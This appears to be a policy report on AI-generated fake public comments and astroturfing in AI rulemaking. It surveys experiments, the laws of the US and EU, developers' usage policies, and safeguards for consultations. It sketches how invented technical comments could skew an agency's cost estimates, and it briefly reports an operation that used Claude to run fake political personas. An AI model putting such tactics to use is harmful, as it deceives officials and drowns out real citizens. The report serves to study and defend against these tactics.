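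Fake accounts do have the advantage that they can post where people are already arguing about AI, as the pro-Nvidia accounts did under McGuire's posts, and there can be hundreds of them. The distinctive feature of astroturfing is the impression that many independent people agree. None of these experiments tested it, because participants interacted with only one model or read only one message. A reader who isn't persuaded by a single argument might still be swayed if forty apparent neighbours made it, but we don't know by how much.

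### Emails to state legislators

In 2020, Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner of Cornell University tested whether American state legislators would answer machine-written mail. They describe the experiment in Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement*. Students wrote left-leaning and right-leaning letters on six issues, including gun control, taxes and policing. The researchers trained GPT-3 on the letters, had it write more, and sent 32,398 emails to about 7,200 legislators, alternating between human-written and machine-written letters.

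Legislators answered the machine-written emails only about two percentage points less often than the human-written ones. Reply rates were almost identical on gun control and health policy. The rate for machine-written emails was slightly higher on education, though that difference could easily be chance, and about four points lower on policing, taxes and reproductive rights.

A reply shows that an office considered the sender worth answering, but it doesn't show that the letter affected a vote. In many offices, the person who answers routine mail isn't the person who decides. The students wrote for both sides as part of the research, so their letters didn't express the views of actual constituents either. The experiment therefore also shows how readily an office will answer an invented constituent when a human writes the letter.

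The results are now dated. GPT-3 made mistakes that revealed a machine had written the emails, such as one from a "Rebecca Johnson" who claimed to be a single father. Current models rarely make such mistakes, so they might close the remaining gap. But few legislative offices had reason to suspect machine-written mail in 2020, and many do now. The experiment is worth repeating, although it would waste the time of several thousand offices with fake mail.

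### Do large numbers of comments change rules?

Agencies appear to give little weight to the number of comments they receive. *Lost in the Flood?* (2019), a working paper, examined more than 1,000 mass comment campaigns to the US Environmental Protection Agency between 2012 and 2016. The agency acknowledged the campaigns to a limited degree, but the paper found no sign that they changed the substance of its rules.

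In *Who Gets Heeded?*, Fan and Yao (2026) studied the same agency in more detail. They split its draft rules into individual obligations, such as a deadline or a pollution limit, and used a language model to match comments to each one. The agency revised 69 percent of the obligations that at least five commenters had addressed, against 51.5 percent of the rest. Much of that gap could come from differences between rules rather than the influence of comments, since a controversial rule attracts more comments and may get more revision for other reasons. Among obligations within the same rule, the link between comments and revision was weaker and could have been due to chance.

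Which side the commenters took also made no clear difference. The agency revised 62 percent of the obligations that somebody had opposed and 68 percent of those that somebody had supported. If the agency were counting votes, it should have revised the opposed obligations more often. Most of the revisions affected obligations that no commenter had mentioned.

None of this rules out an indirect effect. Judge-Lord found that pressure campaigns bring in members of Congress, who can influence an agency in ways a form letter can't. The air-quality board in Southern California was a group of directors casting votes, rather than an expert agency writing a technical response.

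### Why a good argument may count for more

The content of a comment can affect a rule even where the number of comments doesn't. *DOCKET* (2026) sampled 1,000 cases in which a comment matched a provision in both the draft and the final rule, and used a language model to compare them. The model judged that the final rule had taken specific wording from the comment in 13.8 percent of cases, and that the agency had addressed the concern in its own words in another 15.8 percent.

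A person who checked some of these judgements agreed with 80 percent of the claims of borrowed wording. At that rate, the first figure would fall to about 11 percent, before adding any cases the model missed. The sample contained only comments that dealt with a particular provision, so the share among all comments must be smaller. Similar wording also doesn't prove that the agency got it from that commenter. Still, one in nine is a high success rate for a letter that costs almost nothing to send.

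Tran and colleagues cite a survey of 115 former regulators at the Environmental Protection Agency, who said they valued comments with data and technical recommendations. They also cite research that found businesses had more influence on final rules than other commenters did. Businesses usually know what a rule would cost them and can afford lawyers to suggest alternative wording. A language model can also draft alternative wording and fabricate cost figures.

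### Many plausible technical comments

This suggests a subtler campaign than 50,000 angry letters. Suppose an agency is drafting a rule that would make AI developers test their models before release, and it receives 200 technical comments from small software firms that don't exist. Each is ten pages long, with its own cost estimates and citations. If a staff member needs three hours to read a comment and check its sources, the 200 comments will take 600 hours, or 15 working weeks.

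The campaign could also bias the agency's evidence without delaying anything. If six real firms tell the agency that the tests would cost $50,000 a year and six invented firms say $300,000, the average estimate rises to $175,000. The rule might then fail a cost-benefit analysis that it would otherwise have passed, even if the agency never counted comments as votes.

The persuasion experiments give some reason to expect errors in such comments. The most persuasive conversations in them contained about 22 checkable claims, of which six or seven were wrong. A ten-page comment could contain many more. An expert can need an afternoon to refute false claims that a model wrote in seconds, and if the agency ignores them, a court may ask why.

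Legal scholars worried about a similar problem before language models existed. Wendy Wagner uses the term "information capture" for when well-resourced groups gain an advantage by submitting more technical material than others can handle. Another study that Tran and colleagues cite found that opponents of US tobacco rules relied more than supporters did on sources that had not passed peer review or had conflicts of interest.

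This method has limits because an invented software firm needs more than the name and town that are enough for an invented shopkeeper. It ought to have a website, customers and someone who answers the phone. A few officials who know the industry might notice that they had never heard of any of the 200. Tran and colleagues also found relatively little evidence in businesses' comments, so a large campaign of this kind is unlikely to have reached AI dockets. The danger is probably greater on a small scale, because five or ten invented experts could pass as newcomers to a new field.

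### What suspicion does to real letters

Fake comments can also do harm by making officials doubt the real ones. Kreps and Kriner argue that legislators have traditionally treated mail as a sign of how much people care, because writing a letter takes effort. If a machine can do the writing, a letter is weaker evidence that its sender cares. They expect officials to discount the volume of mail and rely more on polls and town meetings.

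It is reasonable to predict that fake letters will make officials more sceptical of genuine ones, but nobody seems to have measured this. The 2020 experiment recorded replies to particular emails, not whether offices became more sceptical of everyone else's. The best-documented official reaction to mass fakery suggests the opposite. The British government discarded the automated responses to its vaping consultation and analysed the rest as usual. It could do this because the bots were easy to identify. An official who believes that a third of the letters are fake but can't tell which may well give all of them less weight.

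Letters that real constituents write with AI can also be weaker evidence of how much they care. A constituent who asks a chatbot to write to her senator may care deeply about the subject, but she has spent one minute on the letter instead of an hour. If many people do this, officials will have good reason to infer less from each letter.

There is slightly better evidence on how people react to covert persuasion. In the basic income experiment, users whose chatbot covertly argued with them were a little more likely to call it biased and a little less willing to keep using it, but their stated trust in it hardly changed. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that a general warning before a conversation helps people resist a persuasive model. A similar warning to a legislator's staff might protect them from fake letters, but it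 could also make them doubt a real constituent who writes in careful, formal English.

Such doubts do the most harm to people who have no other way to reach an official. A translator who fears for her job usually can't ask for a meeting, as a large AI developer can. If officials give her letter less weight, the developer's meeting has more influence. A company could therefore benefit from a flood of obvious fakes on its own side if nobody traced them back to it. There is no evidence that any company has tried this.

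### How much should this worry us?

Fake posts seem less likely to swing public opinion on AI than feared. The large persuasive effects come from conversations that people were paid to have, and they are about 90 percent smaller when the persuasion has to reach people in their ordinary lives. Rival campaigns would also cancel out some of each other's influence. In 2025, 80 percent of Americans already had an opinion on the broad question of whether AI needs safety rules.

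But many decisions about AI rules don't depend on broad public opinion. Few voters have a firm view on whether federal law should override a state's reporting requirements for AI developers, and people are generally easier to persuade on questions they haven't thought about. The decision may rest with a committee of a dozen legislators who get very little mail on the subject. Forty letters could look to them like widespread public concern, and research on national samples doesn't test how those legislators would react.

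A campaign can also be worth funding even if it is unlikely to succeed. Opponents of the Southern California heater rules said the rules would cost $7 billion. If that is right, a one-in-a-thousand chance of stopping such rules would be worth $7 million to the people who would have to pay. That is more than the broadband industry spent on its 8.5 million fake comments.

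## Which laws and company rules apply?

American law treats the parts of a fake campaign differently. Filing a comment in a real person's name without their consent is often a crime. Inventing a commenter can also be a crime, depending on where the comment goes and what tools the sender used. Hiding the sponsor is mostly lawful, and so is using a language model to write the text.

| What someone does | Federal law | State law |
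|---|---|---|
| Files under a real person's name without consent | A crime if the false name could influence an agency's decision | Often unlawful impersonation or fraud |
| Invents a person | The same law could apply | Impersonation laws usually need a real victim; California has a new ban if the sender uses AI |
| Hides who is paying | Mostly lawful, except for foreign sponsors and some election spending | Some states make sponsors of paid campaigns register |
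| Uses AI to write their own comment | Lawful | Lawful, though California's protection covers only an ordinary volume |

### Stolen names

The most relevant federal statute, section 1001 of the criminal code, sets a prison term of up to five years for knowingly and wilfully making a materially false statement in a matter before the federal government. A statement is material if it could influence the decision. A forger could argue that a false name isn't material, because an agency is supposed to weigh arguments rather than count signatures. That defence is weaker if the comment's persuasiveness depends on who wrote it, as with a nurse's account of an AI error on her own ward.

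Section 1001 is narrower for submissions to Congress, where it applies mainly to administrative paperwork and committee investigations. A forged constituent letter about an AI bill would probably fall outside it. The federal wire fraud law is also of little use, because it requires a scheme to obtain money or property. In *Kelly v. United States* (2020), the Supreme Court held that a regulatory decision is not property, even when officials make it for corrupt reasons.

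State law fills some of the gap. New York makes it a crime to impersonate someone to gain a benefit or to injure or defraud another person. California bans credibly impersonating a real person online to harm or defraud someone. Prosecutors have to prove that purpose, which is harder when the only harm to the victim was the use of their name.

New York's attorney general took civil action against the firms behind the industry's fake net neutrality comments. In 2021, three lead generators agreed to pay $4.4 million, including $3.7 million from Fluent (Shepardson, 2021). Insurance Journal (2023) attributes about 4.8 million fraudulent comments to Fluent, 329,000 to React2Media and more than 250,000 to Opt-Intelligence. Three more firms settled for a total of $615,000 in 2023. LCX and its principals paid $500,000, including $100,000 to the San Diego district attorney, while Ifficient paid $85,000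 and Lead ID $30,000. Violation Tracker, a database of corporate penalties, lists the LCX case as a civil case over privacy and consumer-protection violations.

The 2021 payments came to about 82 cents per fake comment, more than the roughly 50 cents the broadband group had spent on each. That would have been a decent deterrent if the firms had expected to be caught. But Fluent said the settlement covered "legacy practices" from before late 2018 and would have "little impact" on how it served clients.

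The industry group that paid for the campaign was not penalised, although its organisers had ignored warning signs, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *N.Y. Attorney General* (2021). One contractor had copied personal details from a data breach. In her announcement, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2021), Attorney General Letitia James urged lawmakers to strengthen the laws against deceptive and unauthorised comments.

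### Invented people

When a commenter is invented, there is no victim to complain, and impersonation laws such as California's don't apply because they protect only real people. Section 1001 could still apply to comments in a federal docket, but showing materiality would be just as difficult. None of New York's six settlements involved the student who filed millions of net neutrality comments under made-up names.

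A commenter can use a false name without misleading anyone about public support. Regulations.gov allows anonymous comments, and a comment signed "Worried in Fresno" still represents one real person. If she signs comments as forty different residents, she makes public support look larger than it is.

California also has a law against bots that hide what they are, but it covers only attempts to sell something or to influence a vote in an election. It doesn't cover a bot that poses as a shopkeeper while lobbying against an AI bill.

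### California's SB 1159

In September 2026 California passed a law aimed at this gap. It forbids anyone to "knowingly use artificial intelligence to falsely represent that a natural person" contacted or appeared before a government agency, according to the final text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026). The Assembly passed it 74–0 and the Senate gave final approval 37–0, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1159* (2026). Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September, and it should take effect on 1 January 2027.

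The ban covers an operator who has a model invent forty residents, and probably one who has it write letters in the names of real people who never agreed. It doesn't cover the same forgeries if a human wrote them. CiviClick denies using AI in the Southern California heater case, which inspired the bill. If that is true, the new ban would not have applied to its emails even if every name on them was forged.

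The merger website would probably escape as well, because real people submit its letters.

The clause also specifies no penalty. A prosecutor or private plaintiff would presumably have to enforce it through another law, so its practical effect is uncertain.

The rest of the act changes definitions in California's laws on public records, open meetings, state rulemaking, environmental review and the coast, so that terms such as "person" and "member of the public" exclude AI systems. *SB 1159* (2026), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of an earlier draft, notes that no agency was treating AI systems as people and that the effect of the change was "not entirely clear".

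The committee proposed two important amendments, one adding the ban on false representation and the other protecting people who use AI for their own dealings with government, including people with disabilities, as long as the volume and frequency are "reasonably consistent with ordinary participation". Somebody who has a chatbot write one objection is safe, but somebody who has it write 86, roughly the average for the commenters on Japan's energy plan, might not be. The act doesn't specify a number or what an agency should do with the extra comments.

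Two civil liberties groups opposed the bill. The First Amendment Coalition feared that an agency could declare someone to be an AI and leave their comment out of the record. Oakland Privacy pointed out that people may speak at local meetings under an alias, and that officials could hardly check who was human without invading speakers' privacy. The amendments only partly address these objections, because they protect honest users of AI without specifying how officials should recognise them.

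The act lets agencies use the detection tools that another state law requires large AI developers to provide. But the committee describes those tools as covering audio, images and video. If they still cover only those, they can't check whether AI wrote a letter.

Politicians have made the law sound broader than it is. A company may still secretly pay a firm to recruit real people and supply their letters. Yet the Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026) summarises the law as ensuring that comments at local meetings come from "real people, not AI bots". The bill's author said that "Public comment is not for sale in California", according to the Office of Senator Christopher Cabaldon.

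### The Comment Integrity and Management Act

Congress has been considering a bill for more than two years. The House passed the first version by voice vote on 6 May 2024, according to LegiScan's *US HB7528* (2024). A Senate committee approved a rewritten version that December, according to FastDemocracy's *Comment Integrity and Management Act of 2024* (2024), but the full Senate never voted on it, and the bill died when that Congress ended.

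Clay Higgins, a Louisiana Republican, reintroduced the bill in July 2026 to stop "automated content generated by bad actors" from drowning out Americans' voices, according to his office. The House oversight committee approved it 24–19 a week later. Legis1 reports that only Republicans voted for it and only Democrats against it, a sharp change from the voice vote two years earlier. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2026) lists no action after the committee vote.

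The committee's text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9643* (2026), would not ban AI-written comments. It would make agencies do three main things:

- check, "to the greatest extent possible", that a human being submitted each electronic comment;
- label mass comments as such when they publish them;
- adopt a policy on how they post and consider mass comments and "computer-generated" ones, meaning those whose substance comes mainly from software.

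Congress's auditors would also have two years to report on how common computer-generated comments are and how to identify them, which would be useful because few measurements exist.

The human check would have stopped some of the automated filing of 2017, but a person could still submit letters by hand in other people's names, because the bill wouldn't require agencies to confirm that the named commenter exists or agreed. The labels could also fall mostly on honest form letters, since model-written variations might escape them unless agencies interpret "substantively identical" broadly. But the bill calls mass comments "a vital part of the regulatory process" and doesn't change how agencies consider them, so a label shouldn't count against anyone.

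The bill covers only comments on proposed federal rules, so it would not have applied to the AI Action Plan, which began with a request for information.

A narrower Senate bill would go further on public lands. According to Congress Docket's *American Voices in Federal Lands Act* (2025), the Bureau of Land Management would consider comments only from US citizens and would have to deter AI participation. That would exclude a legal immigrant who ranches beside federal land, which seems a serious harm to accept in order to keep out bots.

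### What lobbyists and nonprofits can leave out

Hiding the sponsor is the easiest part of an astroturfing campaign to do legally. The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 requires people paid to contact federal officials to register if they meet certain thresholds of time and money. A firm that only recruits citizens to contact officials makes no such contact itself, and written comments filed in a public proceeding don't count as lobbying contacts. A firm could therefore fill a federal AI docket with letters for a secret client without registering.

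The Federal Regulation of Lobbying Act of 1946 came closer to covering astroturfing than current federal lobbying law does. In *United States v. Harriss* (1954), the Supreme Court upheld its disclosure requirements for lobbyists who pressured Congress themselves or through "an artificially stimulated letter campaign". The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 replaced that law, and in 2007 the Senate voted down a proposal to make paid grassroots firms report their work. Some states are stricter. Washington State, for example, requires sponsors of larger grassroots campaigns to register and disclose their spending and main contributors.

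Build American AI and Public First Action are 501(c)(4) nonprofits, which can keep their donors secret. Their annual tax returns list the highest-paid contractors who received more than a certain amount, but a return covering 2026 might not appear until November 2027, long after legislators have voted on the relevant bills.

A super PAC's money often passes through several groups. The super PAC Leading the Future had spent about $52 million when Koltai (2026) examined its filings for *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*. It had sent $20 million to a group that courts Democratic voters and another $20 million to one that courts Republicans. One group's ad praised a candidate for fighting Trump's movement and the other's praised a "MAGA warrior", but neither mentioned AI. All of this is lawful, and a patient reader can use the records to trace the money to its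 source.

Money on the other side is harder to trace. Public First Action gave three super PACs $24.3 million. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic had by then given Public First Action $40 million, on the condition that nobody use it for elections. The group may well have kept Anthropic's money separate and paid the super PACs from other gifts. But it doesn't have to publish accounts that would show this, so outsiders have to take its word for it. Even a properly separated gift can free up other money for elections.

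Payments out of a super PAC can also be hard to trace. A 2026 complaint concerns payments that Leading the Future made through newly formed Delaware companies. Delaware doesn't require a limited liability company to name its owners when it registers, and a super PAC generally reports the company it pays, not the subcontractors who do the work. Paying a new company is legal in itself, and a complaint is only an accusation. But with this arrangement, readers may not be able to learn who ran a campaign even from a filing that lists every payment. Leading the Future says that an unnamed vendor used the Acutus site without the group's knowledge, which raises the same difficulty.

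Outside groups that file briefs in federal appeals courts generally have to disclose whether a party or anyone else helped pay for them. No similar general requirement applies to comments on federal rules.

### When a paid endorsement needs a label

The FTC treats a hidden financial connection between an endorser and a seller as deceptive, so an influencer who is paid to praise a blender must tell viewers about the payment. Since October 2024, the FTC has also had a rule against fake reviews, including AI-generated ones. That rule prohibits an AI company from inventing a satisfied customer for its chatbot, but it doesn't apply if the company invents a shopkeeper who dislikes an AI bill, because she isn't reviewing a product.

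The FTC's authority covers commerce, and advocacy about legislation mostly falls outside it. Election law requires its own labels, but mainly from political committees and on advertisements about candidates. A nonprofit's video about China and AI that mentions no candidate will usually need neither an FTC disclosure nor an election-law label. The two mothers paid by Build American AI still labelled their videos as advertisements, which was probably more than the law required, but they didn't name the sponsor. On paper, FARA requires more disclosure when the sponsor is foreign.

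A post about Nvidia could be product advertising or political speech. Praise for its chips looks like advertising, while an argument for letting the company sell them to China is political, even if the same person pays for both.

### Europe's rules

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to mark AI output. A later amendment gave developers of systems already on the market in August 2026 until 2 December that year to add the marks. Developers don't have to mark output when the system only helps with standard editing or doesn't substantially change what the user wrote.

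Article 50 also has rules that apply more directly to a site like Acutus. Developers must design AI systems that talk to people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious. "Michael Chen" would be hard to defend under that rule. Organisations that publish AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose that AI produced it, unless a human has reviewed the text and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it. Acutus's operators might have claimed that exemption based on a few clicks, and a regulator would then have to decide whether a review lasting under a minute counts.

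The AI Act's disclosure rule covers AI-generated text published to inform the public. A letter to a ministry probably isn't published for that purpose, so the rule would rarely apply to consultation responses. The Act also exempts people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes.

The EU's regulation on political advertising, which has applied since October 2025, requires each advertisement to carry a label, name its sponsor and give readers access to details of the spending. It covers paid messages designed to influence a "legislative or regulatory process", as well as those about elections. A paid influencer campaign against a European AI law would therefore need to disclose what Build American AI's videos left out. Unpaid personal opinions are exempt.

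The definition still leaves some cases unclear. It clearly covers a video that urges viewers to oppose a particular bill, but one on "why beating China is so important" might pass as general commentary. Google and Meta also stopped accepting political advertising in the EU rather than comply with the rules, so small campaign groups as well as large companies lost a cheap advertising channel.

### How far a ban could go

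The First Amendment to the US constitution protects speech, the right to petition the government and a good deal of anonymity. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the Supreme Court sided with Margaret McIntyre, who had handed out leaflets against a school tax and signed some of them only as "concerned parents and tax payers". Ohio fined her $100 for leaving out her name, and the court held that the state couldn't apply its ban on anonymous leaflets to her. The precedent complicates any attempt to outlaw every misleading hint of wider support, because her signature arguably gave such a hint.

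The US Supreme Court has ruled on a case of corporate astroturfing. In the 1950s, a group of railroads hired a publicity firm to turn Pennsylvanians against the trucking industry, using material that appeared to come from independent groups. The truckers sued under antitrust law. In *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), the court disapproved of the methods but ruled for the railroads, because antitrust law doesn't punish attempts to influence government. Other laws can still apply, but the decision makes it hard for a competitor to sue over a fake campaign.

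A general ban on AI-written comments would reach many people who deceive nobody. It would cover the shop owner whose objection Claude translated from Vietnamese, a blind man who dictates to a chatbot, and Ruth Olander if she agrees with her trade association's AI-written letter and sends it. The government would have to show why it needed to silence these people to stop forgers when narrower laws against forgery are available. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court refused to treat all lies as unprotected speech, but the leading opinion accepted laws against lying to federal officials. Courts have already blocked two California laws on deceptive AI content in elections.

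Disclosure requirements are easier to defend in court than bans. The Supreme Court has upheld them for lobbyists in *Harriss* and for election advertising in *Citizens United* (2010). But in *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), it struck down California's requirement that all charities report their major donors to the state, because the state had collected far more information than it used. A law requiring the sponsors of paid comment campaigns to identify themselves would be more likely to survive a challenge than one requiring every advocacy group to disclose all its donors.

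### What AI developers forbid

Developers can forbid lawful uses of their products, and their written rules prohibit much more than American law does. OpenAI's usage policies, as revised in October 2025, ban impersonation, political campaigning and lobbying. Taken literally, the ban on lobbying could cover a charity that openly uses OpenAI's tools to draft a letter to a senator, so the company has to decide which cases to act on.

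Anthropic's policy, revised in September 2025, focuses more on deception. It bans using Claude to create political movements that misrepresent their source or scale, or to send officials bulk automated messages that hide their artificial origin. Of the four companies' policies, this one most closely matches what most people mean by astroturfing. It would cover a secretly funded alliance with real members if Claude wrote its material.

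Google's generative AI policy bans impersonating someone, or presenting AI output as solely human work, in order to deceive. Meta's licence for its downloadable Llama models has similar terms and also forbids fake online engagement. On Facebook and Instagram, Meta removes networks of accounts that mislead people about who runs them, whether or not they use AI.

Enforcement depends mainly on what a company can see. OpenAI and Anthropic can search the requests that users send, ban accounts and publish what they find. In 2025 Anthropic reported banning a commercial operation that had used Claude to run more than a hundred fake political personas for clients in several countries. The operation used Claude to write comments and to decide when each persona should like or share other people's posts. Google and Meta publish reports on the influence networks they remove from their platforms. But Meta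 can't monitor what people generate with a Llama model once they have downloaded it. The licence gives Meta grounds to sue over misuse, but only if Meta learns about it.

An account ban is also a mild punishment. The operator can open another account or switch to a different developer's model, and the sponsor usually loses nothing.

### Who checks the developer?

These policies are contracts between a company and its customers, and the company decides when to enforce them. That works reasonably well when the offender is a Chinese contractor, but less well when the campaign would help the company.

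If an investigator at OpenAI found that a vendor for the super PAC Leading the Future was using ChatGPT to write posts by invented citizens, the rules would require a ban. But OpenAI's president helps fund the super PAC, and publishing the case would embarrass him and help the company's opponents. An investigator at Anthropic would face a similar problem with a vendor for Public First Action. There is no evidence that either company has withheld such a finding. Neither appears to have published one about its own side of the debate, and outsiders can't tell whether that is because there was nothing to find.

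Company rules apply even less to executives and contractors. An executive who donates as a private citizen isn't using the company's product, so the company's usage policy doesn't cover the donation. If the money ultimately pays a vendor that uses a rival's model, the executive's company won't have records of that use.

Public authorities can demand those records, but they need a reason to ask. New York's attorney general had repeated text and thousands of angry victims to start from, and still didn't establish who was behind the net neutrality comments until four years after people filed them. A campaign that sent varied letters from invented people would provide neither lead. Journalists and watchdogs have exposed more of the campaigns about AI than any authority has, mostly because operators made mistakes, such as Acutus sending its private editing code to every visitor.

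Anthropic's watermark provides a small check that doesn't depend on the company's own investigators. Anthropic decides who can use the detection service, but a journalist with access could test a suspicious letter for signs of Claude, even if the letter favours Anthropic.

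## How can a consultation on AI protect itself?

A consultation can make fake comments harder to submit, look for them afterwards and limit what anyone gains by submitting them. Each safeguard has gaps, and most also deter some honest people from commenting. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS) has provided American agencies with official advice on the problem since 2021.

### What ACUS recommended

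ACUS commissioned the report *Mass, Computer-Generated, and Fraudulent Comments* (2021), which warned that such comments waste staff time and can damage public trust in rules. Its members then adopted 17 recommendations, published as *Managing Mass, Computer-Generated, and Falsely Attributed Comments* (2021).

For mass comment campaigns, they advised agencies to share software that finds duplicates and to let organisers file one letter with many signatures. An agency could post a single copy of a form letter, as long as its published total included the other copies. For computer-generated comments, they recommended tests that screen out automated programs and a label on any comment the agency identified as machine-written. For falsely attributed comments, they wanted people to be able to report the misuse of their names, even after the deadline, and have the comment removed or made anonymous.

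Most of this is sensible, but it depends on somebody noticing that a comment is fake. People whose names a lobbying firm has used won't report it unless they happen to search a docket they have probably never heard of. None of the 17 recommendations would make organisers disclose who paid them. ProMarket (2021), a University of Chicago publication, noted that ACUS's preliminary report took a very different perspective from that of New York's attorney general, who had investigated the special interests behind the fake net neutrality comments.

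Free Press, which campaigns on media policy, had the opposite worry. It welcomed that ACUS's latest draft tried to separate real comments from fake ones, but feared the draft might still treat real mass comments as a disruption. The final version says that widespread participation isn't a problem, and leaves open how much weight agencies should give to the number of comments.

### What agencies have adopted

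The General Services Administration, which runs Regulations.gov, has kept the site's reCAPTCHA test. Some agencies also group duplicate comments and post one copy. The Environmental Protection Agency received 121,798 comments on a water rule whose comment period closed in October 2026 but had posted only 2,095, according to Marcum and Haddad. They attribute much of the gap to 47 records that each represent a whole campaign.

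The site's bulk-upload tool let advocacy groups collect comments on their own websites and submit them together. ACUS had described it as a help to agencies, but GSA disabled it in August 2025, according to Harvard EELP's *GSA Disabled Advocacy Group Comment Tool* (2025). GSA's notice, quoted by the news site Common Dreams, made an exception only for approved uses by federal agencies. The advocacy group Public Citizen said in *Trump Quietly Removes Public Comment Tool* that the change would make commenting much harder for individuals and small businesses.

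The old tool had weak limits. Brookings reported a cap of 500 comments an hour, which would let one organisation file 20,000 in 40 hours. But each user needed a key, so GSA could trace a batch to an organisation and cut off that organisation's access. The water rule shows that mass campaigns have continued without the tool. If organisers now send supporters to the public form, their role may be harder to see.

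ACUS is looking at the subject again. In April 2026 it sought consultants for a new project on processing comments, according to Yale Journal on Regulation's *ACUS Update* (2026), and in October it asked for public views. Marcum and Paine found that agencies using Regulations.gov published about 279,000 comments on rules a year from 2008 to 2015 and 1.52 million a year from 2016 to 2025.

### Checks at submission

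| Safeguard | What it stops | What it misses | Cost | Whom it may exclude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human check, such as reCAPTCHA | Simple scripts | People who paste in model-written letters | Low | Some disabled people |
| Email confirmation | Use of a stranger's real email address | Addresses that the campaign controls | Low | People without email |
| Verified identity | Most invented people and stolen names | Real people recruited by a hidden sponsor | High | People without identity papers; whistleblowers |
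| Registration for bulk filers | Anonymous mass uploads | Campaigns that use the ordinary form | Moderate | Small groups without staff |
| Sponsor disclosure | Secrecy by organisers who won't lie | Organisers who will | Low to ask, high to verify | Supporters who fear retaliation |
| Disclosure of AI use | Very little | Anyone who lies | Low | People who need AI to write and fear officials will discount their comments |

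The reCAPTCHA test can't verify that the person submitting a comment is the person named on it, so GSA overstated its protection when it introduced the test as admitting only "real people". AI agents that can operate a web browser may now get past it too.

Email confirmation would do more if agencies required it. According to *Frequently Asked Questions* from OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, Regulations.gov sends a confirmation only to commenters who ask for one. An agency could instead hold each comment until someone clicks a link in the email. If a firm had used a resident's real email address, she would learn of the forgery before the agency counted it. This would have worked less well in the net neutrality consultation, where many comments came from disposable email addresses, because a campaign can open such addresses and click the links itself.

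Verifying identity is the strongest check on names, but it also places the greatest burden on honest people. An engineer at an AI company who wants to report that her employer skipped a safety test may not trust the government with her passport details. An immigrant without papers may have good reason not to take part at all. Nader Afzalan, who teaches at Berkeley, suggested to Planning Magazine that agencies could validate people first and then grant them anonymity. A separate body could check the engineer's identity and give her a single-use code. The agency would then know that she was real without learning her name, though she would still have to trust the body that checked her identity.

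Kelly Hickler, a planning consultant, prefers lighter checks, such as asking for a ZIP code. These protect privacy better, but a language model can invent a ZIP code as easily as a name. For a national consultation on AI, optional verification seems the best compromise, as long as staff still read the unverified comments.

A consultation that asks about sponsors should cover every industry with a likely interest, which the British vaping consultation did not do. An AI consultation could ask commenters whether anyone else requested, drafted or paid for their comment, and require organisers of mass campaigns to name their main funders. Organisers should be asked separately because someone who used the merger website could have named the group behind it but not the group's donors.

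Requiring people to disclose their use of AI seems likely to do more harm than good. Officials would become suspicious of a shop owner who admits that Claude translated her objection, but not of a firm that invents forty residents and hides its use of AI.

### Checks after submission

Contacting named senders is the most direct test of whether they exist and agreed to the use of their names. The air district in Southern California tried this but got too few replies to draw a conclusion. A better procedure is to choose names at random, try to reach each person several times by different means, and report how many never answered.

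A small random sample can uncover widespread forgery. If a share p of the names is unauthorised, the chance that a sample of n names includes at least one unauthorised name is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If 2 percent are unauthorised, a sample of 150 has about a 95 percent chance of including one. To detect the forgery, the agency still has to reach the person named and get an honest answer. Sampling can't expose a hidden sponsor when the senders are real, and it leaves out anonymous commenters. A call from a government office may also frighten people, so staff should ask only whether the person sent the comment.

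Grouping similar comments saves reading time and has few drawbacks, but staff can miss a good point inside a group. A nurse sending a union's form letter may add two sentences about an AI system that missed a patient's sepsis. ACUS recommended software that picks out the unique content, and staff should read those additions separately.

Agencies could also publish when each comment arrived and whether it came through the form, by email or in a bulk upload. With this data, researchers could have tested the British government's claim that bots sent most of the vaping responses. Internet addresses are more sensitive. Even if the agency replaced them with code numbers, an engineer commenting from her office could have the same code as her employer's official submission, which would expose her. It would be safer to let vetted researchers examine the addresses under a confidentiality agreement.

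### Giving reasons more weight than numbers

Comment totals are unreliable even without fake people. Marcum and Haddad found that a maintenance order for a single Airbus Canada aircraft model showed 656,575 comments received and four posted. They can't prove that somebody exploited a flaw in the comment form, but they know of no other explanation. GSA has fixed the form but has not corrected the old totals.

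Answering each argument once removes the reward for sending copies, but staff still need to verify any fact that could change the decision. The main drawback of this approach is the expert time that verification takes.

Judging comments by their reasons can also disadvantage people who don't write like lawyers. In *DOCKET*, a dataset of 42.3 million comments to 44 federal agencies, industry commenters devoted 63 percent of their claims to economic costs, and law firms devoted 67 percent to legal questions. Individuals wrote more about the environment, health and fairness. Agencies that count only legal and economic arguments as reasons will hear mostly from organisations. A translator's account of losing work to AI is evidence too, although one account can't show how common the problem is.

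Agencies should also explain what they did with suspect comments. ACUS advised them to say in the final rule whether they had removed any and whether they had relied on any they knew to be falsely attributed or computer-generated. If a suspect comment makes a new argument, the agency would be prudent to answer it anyway. This would limit the harm to anyone wrongly suspected while giving a forger only a reply.

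### Asking people who did not volunteer

A docket can't measure public opinion, even if every comment is honest, because people choose whether to comment. If 30 percent of the public oppose an AI rule and opponents are five times as likely to comment as supporters, about 68 percent of the comments will oppose the rule, whether there are 200 comments or two million.

A random-sample survey avoids this problem, and 1,000 respondents give a margin of error of about three percentage points. But surveys collect quick answers to questions somebody else wrote, often on subjects the respondents have barely considered.

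Citizens' assemblies and deliberative polls give people time to learn. An assembly typically brings together several dozen people chosen by lot, who hear from experts over several weekends and write joint recommendations. A deliberative poll uses a larger sample. Participants answer a questionnaire, read briefing materials, discuss them in small groups, question experts and then answer the questionnaire again.

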